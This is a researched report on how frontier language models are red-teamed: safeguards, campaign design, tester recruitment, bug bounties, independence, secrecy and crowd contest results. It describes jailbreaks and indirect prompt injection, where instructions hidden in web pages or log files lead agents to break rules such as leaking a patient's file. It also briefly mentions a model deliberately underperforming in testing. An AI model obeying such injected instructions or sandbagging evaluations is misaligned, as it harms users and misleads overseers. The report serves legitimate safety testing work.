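# Large-scale red-teaming of frontier language models: testers, hours and what the findings show

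## What a red-teaming campaign is and what it tests

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it break its rules, so that its developer can find and fix the weaknesses. A red-teaming campaign is an organised, time-limited effort to do this. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, define it as a "specifically scoped effort" to test one model, one system or one area of concern. Some testers work for the developer, while external testers are people or organisations outside its staff. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has included external testers in its campaigns since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Programs can also generate attacks.

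The public mostly hears about these campaigns through one-line results. According to ITPro, Anthropic said when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that a programme for outside testers had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". How informative such a result is depends on the safeguards the testers faced and how the campaign was run.

### The safeguards a tester faces

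A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, and a current frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) has several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts them by where they act. Refusal training acts on the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of declined requests, or rewards it for declining, until it refuses dangerous questions. This changes the model's behavior but not its underlying capabilities, so a differently worded question can sometimes still draw them out. Classifiers are separate automated systems that screen requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous.

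Access rules determine who may use a model and which of its abilities they may use. For instance, Anthropic offers a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, a second version of the model behind Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. As a further layer, developers monitor accounts for misuse and can shut users out. OpenAI warns in its *Usage policies* (2026) that users who get around safeguards may lose access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI calls the whole arrangement "defense in depth".

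A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a publisher might offer readers a chatbot that answers questions about all its crime novels, and train it never to name a murderer. The chatbot would refuse a reader who asked outright, but a wording that made it name the murderer anyway would be a jailbreak. The jailbreak would be narrow if it revealed the murderer in one novel and little else, and universal if it worked across the catalogue.

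Now the publisher adds a classifier that checks every answer against a list of culprits and blocks any match. The old wording still makes the chatbot write the name, but the name never reaches the reader's screen. If the reader keeps trying, account monitoring may end the attempt. If the publisher pays each reader who reports a wording that gets a name onto the screen, it is running a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report.

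The second layer catches what the first one misses because refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, while a classifier on the answers checks the finished text, however innocent the question looked. An attacker therefore has to get past both at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers may build a monitoring model for a single category of misuse, which leaves harmful answers in other categories much easier to obtain. It adds that a monitoring model weaker than the model it guards may misinterpret an exchange that the stronger model handles well. These gaps are a reason to run both kinds of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Testing a layer alone shows where that layer is weak, and testing the layers together can reveal faults that arise only from their combination.

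Safeguards can block a request without refusing it. When Fable 5's safeguards flag certain cyber, biology or chemistry requests, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. A tester can therefore receive a fluent answer even though the attempt failed, so graders need to know which model wrote it.

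Anthropic also tuned these safeguards to err on the side of blocking. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they sometimes catch harmless requests. A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin complicates grading because a tester who gets an answer to one of these requests has bypassed the classifier but may not have obtained anything dangerous.

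### Testing safeguards and testing capabilities

What an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards is a separate question from how hard it is to get past them. The publisher could test this by switching off the chatbot's refusals and asking it who the culprit is in each novel. If it mostly guesses wrong, a jailbreak would reveal little. Developers test for dangerous knowledge in the same way, using what OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

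For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a model without safeguards. The specialists designed biological scenarios, worked through them from beginning to end, and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Because the model had no safeguards, these scores don't measure how well the safeguards work. OpenAI therefore calls this work "probing" and uses "red-teaming" only for stress-testing particular safeguards. The outside organisations that tested GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biosafety did both kinds of work, using the model with and without its safeguards.

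Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically assess a model's capabilities before testing its safeguards. If the model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, the developer applies safeguards and tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The results of the two kinds of test also have to be interpreted together. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or of no use to a novice. When the institute judges a jailbreak, it therefore compares the accuracy of the extracted answers with that of answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

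The term "red-teaming" has been used more loosely than this. Ahmad and colleagues applied it to the work of scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could draft biological experiment protocols, which is a capability test. A count of "red teamers" in an older document may well include both people who did red-teaming and people who tested capabilities.

### The course of a campaign

The first step in a campaign is to choose which harms to test for. The developer's own staff usually make the initial selection, because they have seen the early test results and know where they expect the model to have improved. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area a starting hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading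 pictures and bias. The developer chooses testers to suit the selected harms, though the testers may add others.

Next, the organiser decides which version of the model the testers will have. This choice largely determines what a result can mean, because the layers described above are added at different times. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions, which differ as follows.

| Version the testers receive | What testing can show | What it leaves out |
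|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Emerging capabilities, early enough to influence further training | How safe the released product will be; such versions are also harder to use and may understate what the model can do |
| Before release, with some safeguards | How well refusal training holds | Layers that the developer has yet to add |
| Before release, with safeguards on both model and system | How some of the surrounding layers hold up | Possibly the detection of misuse and the enforcement of rules against users |
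| The released product | All the layers, as users meet them | Any warning before the public has access |

A campaign that ends before release may leave account monitoring largely untested. How testers access the model also matters. An API lets them send prompts by script, while the consumer product shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers side by side.

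Instructions to testers range from an open invitation to explore to a fixed list of threats with a set reporting format. Open instructions suit a search for unfamiliar risks. The work is expensive, and it can be hard on testers, who have to think like attackers and read whatever they get the model to produce. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

Testers submit the prompt, the model's answer, the category of harm and a risk rating, often with reasons for the rating. When grading a report, the developer must decide whether any of its policies covers the case before judging whether the model misbehaved. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that converses in speech, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. This created a risk of fraud and impersonation, and it was also not how the product was supposed to sound. OpenAI used the testers'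 data to build safeguards against the imitation and an automated test for departures from the approved voices.

Developers can fix a weakness by retraining the model or by strengthening another layer of defence. Testers of OpenAI's early image generators found a class of requests that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI reinforced those defences before release. Developers increasingly turn testers' findings into a reusable test to check such fixes. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that testers had written, had GPT-4 produce many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system now refused each forbidden request or rewrote it sufficiently. This kind of test is easy to repeat with every new version, but it covers only known weaknesses and close variants of them. Finding a different kind of attack would require a new search.

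Developers usually publish the results as a paragraph or table in a system card, the document issued with a model to describe its testing and risks. It may give the versions tested, the areas covered, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples. Publishing everything would be dangerous, because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness. Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. Outside assessors of OpenAI's unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay them or subsidise their use of the model, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Outside readers generally see a campaign's conclusion and only some of the evidence. The product also keeps changing after the campaign ends.

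### Who organises campaigns

Developers run red-teaming campaigns to help them decide whether to release a model and to find faults they need to fix. OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each new stage of use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and has held off releasing some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, that were not yet up to its standards. The most useful result for a developer is often a jailbreak reported early and in enough detail to fix. Through a bug bounty, developers can pay for such reports from people they might never have thought to hire.

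Government institutes want to understand the risks across the whole industry. The UK AI Security Institute works with the leading companies, playing the attacker and helping them fix the weaknesses it finds, but its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI. Its public trends report describes general trends and avoids ranking particular models or developers. This is adequate for policy but less helpful to someone who wants to know how one product performed.

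Contracted firms and research groups answer a more specific question about a particular system, often with methods the developer lacks. They provide a check on a company that would otherwise evaluate its own work. Their independence is limited by who pays them and who approves their publications. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access to a model can give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

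In public competitions, large numbers of people attack many models for prizes, which produces data for comparing the models. The UK institute and the security company Gray Swan AI used attacks from one such contest to test whether more capable models are harder to attack, and found almost no relation between capability and resistance to attack.

Several of these groups can test the same model. Quartz (2026), citing Anthropic, reported that the US government, the UK institute and third-party organisations all tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release.

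### History

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives a full public account of an early large campaign. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Each worker tried to make an assistant say something harmful, chose the worse of two candidate replies at every turn, and rated the attempt from 0 to 4 at the end. The researchers left "harmful" undefined and did not know what expertise the workers had. The workers made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people. They attacked models of three sizes and four types without knowing which they had. Among models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack, but the other types showed no such trend. The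 most resistant type at every size generated sixteen answers and offered the least harmful, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

For GPT-4, OpenAI instead recruited people for their expertise. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges 41 "expert adversarial testers and red teamers" by name. They tested early versions of the model, and their findings informed OpenAI's risk assessments and the system card. OpenAI noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans. Some findings led to later evaluations. For example, after testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, OpenAI built tests of whether one model could encode a passage and another could recover it.

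### How practice has changed since

Outside red-teaming has moved from one-off lists of experts to standing arrangements. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits a long list of outside red teamers. By February 2025, the company had a permanent Red Teaming Network of individual specialists, research institutions and civil society groups, according to an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). It was also working with specialised evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and had opened public bug bounties.

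The target has also changed. In 2022, crowdworkers attacked a model on its own or with a filter that picked among its answers. External testers now often attack a model together with its classifiers, partly to measure how well the classifiers work. Reporting has also become more numerical. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to a US government agency, placed red-teaming under "qualitative" evaluation, in a separate section from quantitative evaluation. Three years later, Anthropic was reporting hours of testing and a count of universal jailbreaks.

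Ahmad and colleagues expected red-teaming to get harder because more robust models would take more effort to jailbreak and more capable models would give answers that fewer people could judge. For example, it takes a trained biologist to tell a working laboratory protocol from a plausible but useless one.

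## Who the expert testers are and how they are recruited

When a developer says that experts tested its model, "experts" can mean two kinds of people. Domain experts know a harmful subject, such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and can judge whether an answer would work in practice. Jailbreak experts know how to get past a language model's safeguards and may know no biology. Anthropic scores the two skills separately in its draft framework for rating jailbreaks. One score reflects how much a jailbreak's output would help people who already know cybersecurity, and another reflects how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use the jailbreak.

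### What each kind of expert misses

A jailbreak expert might get a model to search a program for security flaws and receive a list of ten, each with a line number, a severity rating and a confident explanation. The tester might then report a serious jailbreak, even if a security engineer who read the program would find nine of the flaws harmless because another part of the code already rejects the dangerous input. The tester could not have picked out the real flaw because all ten explanations were equally convincing. Under Anthropic's draft, such an unreliable list lowers the jailbreak's score, since an attacker would still need an expert to sort it.

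A team made up only of domain experts might wrongly conclude that the safeguards work. An engineer might ask the model for an attack in plain professional terms and be refused, when a practised jailbreaker could have got the answer the same day. Testers without domain knowledge can also overlook real danger, because the one detail a specialist lacked may look unimportant to them.

People have already disputed how dangerous Fable 5's outputs are. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported on a researcher who had shared examples of apparently dangerous answers attributed to Fable 5. Anthropic examined them and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The same judgement would carry more weight from outside specialists, because Anthropic's own safeguards were in question.

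Organisers can put jailbreaking specialists and domain experts on one team. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute combined manual and automated jailbreaking with probing by cybersecurity experts. Organisers can also build domain knowledge into the task. Anthropic gave most of its other testers a fixed series of offensive cyber tasks, designed so that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. If a tester couldn't complete a task, the likely cause was therefore the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

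Biology bounties work in a similar way. The developer writes the dangerous questions and grades the answers, so participants need only be skilled at jailbreaking. But the campaign covers only the harms that the question-writers thought of, and a biologist who was free to choose the questions might test for others.

### How OpenAI finds testers

In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI recruits testers. Besides professional background and education, the company may consider age, gender, location and languages. Testers can be individuals with relevant expertise, academic groups or firms that specialise in red-teaming. OpenAI can use its own staff where legal problems or trade secrets make outside testing impractical. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI also invited safety and security researchers to apply to try its next frontier models before release.

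By November 2025, OpenAI was also asking outsiders to review its methods, as it did for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the major laboratories could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and spent several weeks taking reviewers through the method and results. It changed the experiment in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Such reviewers can catch faulty reasoning, but they depend on the developer for the data.

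OpenAI recruits jailbreak testers through private bounty campaigns, and invites anyone interested to apply. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks and pays for other problems, such as text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information (OpenAI, 2026).

### Admission and rewards in jailbreak bounties

In most jailbreak bounties, applicants describe their experience and the developer decides whom to accept. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive access to the model. They earn the main reward if a single jailbreak gets satisfactory answers to an entire set of harmful questions.

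Anthropic runs many of its bounties through HackerOne, a company that operates such programmes for other organisations. Anthropic first offered a reward for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* asked for experienced AI security researchers or people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. Anthropic (2025) set similar conditions for a second round and kept it invitation-only so staff could respond to submissions promptly. The current version, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepts applications at any time.

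OpenAI began its own series with a biology bounty in July 2025. It invited a vetted list of trusted testers and asked other applicants for their name, affiliation and a brief track record (OpenAI, 2025). The GPT-5 bounty it announced that August also combined invitations with applications (OpenAI, 2025), as did the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

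| Announced | Target | Top reward | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased safeguards | $15,000 | A defined number of harmful questions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's unreleased classifiers, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Topics related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | $25,000 | Ten biology and chemistry questions |
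| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | $25,000 | Ten biology and chemistry questions |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $25,000 | Five biology questions |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and, at first, GPT-5.5 | $50,000 | A predefined biosafety challenge |
| Ongoing | Anthropic's most advanced public model and its classifiers | $35,000 | A set of biology questions |

The rewards have at least doubled at both companies. This could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, that developers fear them more, or both, so the size of the reward alone is a poor measure of how strong the safeguards are.

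Payout rules also affect how hard people try. Until July 2026, OpenAI promised the full sum only to the first person with a universal jailbreak. In 2025, it also offered $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several jailbreaks. A tester who expected to come second had little reason to continue. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, with larger payments for more detailed and accurate answers.

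Anthropic has also run bounties on the platform of the security company Gray Swan. For Fable 5, it held a private contest on the model itself and a public one on Opus 4.8 with similar defences. Participants could write their own system prompt and use other AI models, provided that the model under test did the key intellectual work. Entrants to the private contest had to pass verification checks, which Anthropic gives as one reason they made relatively few attempts. Nobody won a reward in the private contest, and Anthropic then continued it as hourly-paid work because of its difficulty and to keep participants engaged.

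Some bounties are open to far more people. In an earlier public challenge with eight levels, Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first set of separate jailbreaks that passed every level. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and $55,000 in payments to four teams.

### Contracted firms and government staff

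Developers also hire firms to do red-teaming. For Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic used Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, and pointed them to examples of tasks it wanted to block. These firms and government testers also use each other's methods. For instance, Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) red team had published in February 2026. For less specialised work, Anthropic recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

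UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its red team has three groups, according to the recruitment notice *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. The misuse group attacks safeguards and develops automated tools for doing so. The alignment group looks for models that act against their developers' intentions, and the control group tests measures meant to contain such models, so a finding from the red team may not concern jailbreaks.

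Most salaries on the team fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Recruits must pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting, and the institute strongly prefers candidates eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. Staff can test several developers' models before release. Unlike bounty hunters, they are paid whether or not they find a jailbreak.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and a later, improved version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, so it is weaker evidence than a report by CAISI. Anthropic has promised US government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its technical staff during testing, and computing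 power. This support should make the tests better informed, but it also makes the testers more reliant on the company they are examining.

### Levels of access

What testers can find depends on which version of the model they receive, which safeguards they can switch off, what information they are given and which tools they may use. When the publisher's chatbot, which must never name a murderer, gives a public user no name, the user may not know whether the chatbot refused or the classifier removed the name. If testers can switch off the classifier, they can see what the chatbot would have written. If they also have a version without refusal training, they can find out whether it can identify the murderer at all.

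Developers use both of these settings. In an account of incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic explained that the models had run without classifiers or misuse monitoring but were not "helpful-only" because they had kept their safety training. Such a model can still refuse tasks, so a poor score may reflect refusals as well as a lack of skill. The score also doesn't measure how well the classifiers work.

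Early access gives a developer time to fix what testers find, but the findings can go out of date. Trajectory Labs developed its most notable jailbreak on an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Ahmad and colleagues warn that results from early models may be useless once the developer adds safeguards or improves the model. Anthropic's ongoing bounty avoids this problem by giving participants free access to a copy of its latest public model with the current classifiers.

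The information testers receive can matter as much as their access to the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside assessors some of its own test results to show where the model had improved. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. An assessor who reads this text may notice that a model is deliberately underperforming, which its answers alone might not reveal. A tester who knows how a classifier works can concentrate on its likely weak points. Such a tester resembles an attacker who has had months to study the system, while a tester without this information is closer to an ordinary person misusing it.

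Anthropic acknowledges several such limits in its Fable 5 bounties. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind or start again. The public contest also used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5. Opus 4.8's defence included a probe, a detector that monitors a model's internal activity and must be trained separately for each model. Anthropic believes the two models' defences are similar, but success or failure against one is only indirect evidence about the other.

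### Independence

Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created the UK institute, stated the main objection to developer-run testing in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." OpenAI's rule that no payment depends on the outcome removes the most direct incentive for testers to report favourable results, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still not want to embarrass its client.

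Bounties give people a financial incentive to find faults, but the developer decides which faults count. Anthropic, for example, reserves "sole criteria and discretion" over which jailbreaks reveal enough harmful information to earn a reward.

Government testers have the strongest claim to independence, because developers neither employ them nor set their pay, but their access to models is less secure. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, which suggests that either company could end it. The institute also recruits leaders from the industry. Its chief technology officer formerly led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This is hard to avoid when much of the field's expertise is within the companies.

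There is some evidence that developers publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 includes a statement by the UK institute, which reported developing a jailbreak for single cyber questions within hours. But publishing findings does not determine how bad a result must be before a developer delays a release. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs externally set thresholds and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

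### Secrecy

OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors define confidential information broadly. In the extracts the company has published, the term includes anything an unreleased model produced and the terms of the contract itself. Under one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover academic work on publicly available versions. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published assessments after OpenAI reviewed them.

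Bounty hunters have less freedom to discuss their work. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to describe the questions, the classifiers or the models they tested. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

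The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping jailbreaks secret while they still work, and perhaps keeping some secret after they are fixed, since they could work on another company's model. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold facts such as the number of testers and their experience, which would help readers interpret a campaign that found nothing.

Anthropic has a more open policy on ordinary software flaws. Under its security bounty, it supports researchers' right to publish their findings but asks them to wait for written confirmation so that both sides can coordinate the timing.

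### Legal risk for uninvited researchers

Researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but doing so may break its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that these terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research. Some researchers fear that they will lose their accounts or face legal action if they test a model or publish the results. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reported that none of the seven leading developers examined offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

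The proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", a company's advance promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies protect good-faith research even when it exposes them to criticism, and that researchers respect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

There is a precedent in conventional security. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and the policy may not cover someone whose only aim is to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

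In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service and support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The scheme is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls.

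A developer might object that attackers would call themselves researchers, and the prompts alone often cannot show whether that is true. Anthropic makes a similar point about cybersecurity work, where whether a test is legitimate or criminal can depend on who is doing it and with whose permission. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as reporting findings promptly, and someone has to decide whether a researcher met them.

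At present, the developer often decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its security bounty policy in good faith, but reserves that judgement for itself ("in our sole determination"). The policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks researchers to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects the people who find them. An independent arbiter would give researchers more certainty, but developers would have to give up some control over who may attack their systems.

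### Strain on testers and gaps in who takes part

Ahmad and colleagues are especially worried about the psychological strain of red-teaming on people from marginalised groups. Someone who checks a model for racist output, for example, may spend the day reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. Anthropic says that the platforms supplying its crowd workers must pay fairly and follow its wellness standards. Those standards are in its procurement contracts, so outsiders can do little to check how well they work. Bounty hunters may see equally unpleasant material without an employer's support, and many earn nothing.

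Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated methods to reduce the time people spend reviewing undesirable content and free them for the most valuable work. People will probably be left with the ambiguous cases, which require close reading.

Developers' recruitment methods also narrow the range of testers. Asking for a track record favours people already known in the field. Anthropic's security bounty excludes residents of countries under US sanctions, and government posts require vetting. Developers have good reason to be selective when they give testers questions about biological weapons, but for other harms the same caution can exclude people with useful knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues mention regional politics and cultural context as subjects on which outsiders notice things that a developer's staff may miss. GPT-4o's testers had varied voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings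 to check whether the model's abilities and refusals were consistent across speakers.

Automated tests fill part of the gap. Anthropic checks how its models respond to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. But each request is a single prepared message, while a native speaker could react to a refusal and try again.

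## What experts, crowds and automated attackers each find

Organisers of large campaigns often present the number of testers as a strength. In *Test Safety at Scale*, a page advertising its contest platform, Gray Swan tells AI developers that "23,000+ people think differently than any internal team." The idea is that a larger group will try more ways to make a model fail.

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses testers have found. Suppose a publisher asks readers to test a chatbot that is meant to discuss its crime novels without naming the murderer. If 900 readers all used the same wording to get a name, the publisher would receive 900 valid reports but learn of only one weakness. It would learn more from ten readers who succeeded with ten different wordings. Organisers usually publish the number of successes, but much less often the number of different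 weaknesses behind them.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports 2,244 participants, who sent an average of about 74 messages each. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they picked tasks from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. The tasks concerned false information, privacy and harm to society.

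The event mainly showed that such an exercise was possible. The White House (2023), whose science office took part, concluded that outside red-teaming, long used in cybersecurity, could work for AI at scale. It expected the data to help researchers see how people approached the tasks and how well the companies' defences worked. CyberScoop reported that the exercise had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, and that AI red-teaming had few standards and no industry able to do it at scale. The total of 165,000 messages is not a count of the different faults visitors found, or of the attacks they made, since one attack can take several messages.

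In 2024 the AI Village, one of the organisers, changed the goal to finding flaws missing from the model's documentation, according to a prizewinner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This made a new flaw worth more than many variations on a known jailbreak.

### The Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan's contests offer cash prizes for successful attacks. The company reports that 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models in the first contest, which ran in September and October 2024 and offered $40,000 in prizes. It then opened a permanent platform, the Arena.

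The contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios in which 22 models worked as agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent had a job, a set of simulated tools and rules to follow. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records private, and the attacker tried to obtain another patient's file. An automated judge scored the attacks, and experts at the UK institute decided appeals.

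Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded nearly five times as often as attacks typed into the chat.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Organisers can therefore save a crowd's attacks and rerun them automatically, which reduces the need to assemble another crowd.

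In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. The contest covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will come across while working for someone else. New scenarios appeared each week until early November.

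Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the platform opened, most AI products were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. He said the platform moved to agents because developers have since made their models more robust and many products now browse the web and act for their users. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

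Fredrikson estimated from the Arena's chat channel that its community had about 15,000 people, and said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them engaged. Gray Swan advertises 23,000. Neither figure measures how many people attack models in a given contest. An earlier contest on indirect prompt injection drew 464 participants.

### How finds are spread among testers

Gray Swan (2025) published a leaderboard of "unique breaks" for the 2025 agent contest. The top five people had 924 each, and the top ten had 8,955 between them. If the leaderboard counts breaks the same way as the contest's total of 62,000, the top ten, who were about 0.5% of entrants, produced 14% of the successes. The average across all entrants was about 31.

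The five-way tie at the top suggests that the score had a ceiling. Since 924 is 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, each of the five may have broken every combination that counted. If so, any one of them alone would have shown that all those combinations were breakable, though the other entrants could still have found different ways to break them.

The contest with 464 people shows more clearly who found the most useful attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. They warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four different people each wrote all the attacks in one of the four widest groups. One of these groups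 worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Successes in this contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but they can include a lot of repetition. The rise therefore doesn't show that more attempts would keep exposing new weaknesses. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a working attack with one word changed counted again. For some models, the total also climbed sharply when someone discovered an attack that worked broadly and people reused it.

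Testers' effort is also uneven. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found a similar imbalance on Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. One user made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts, while the median user made 18. Of the 1,674 users, 41% never solved a challenge, so the number of testers overstates how many found a successful attack.

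The number of testers is therefore a weak guide to how thorough a campaign was, but a large open contest is still a good way to find strong testers. Suppose that one entrant in 200 is as able as the top ten in the 2025 contest. The chance that a random group of *n* entrants includes at least one such person is 1 − (199/200)ⁿ, which is about 39% for 100 people and 92% for 500. An organiser who already knows the top ten can invite them and do without most of the others.

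Developers would probably not have found all of these people by looking at qualifications. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn. Gray Swan and the UK institute offered the ten leaders of the 2025 contest fast-tracked job interviews, and by June of that year the company had hired more than ten Arena participants as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025).

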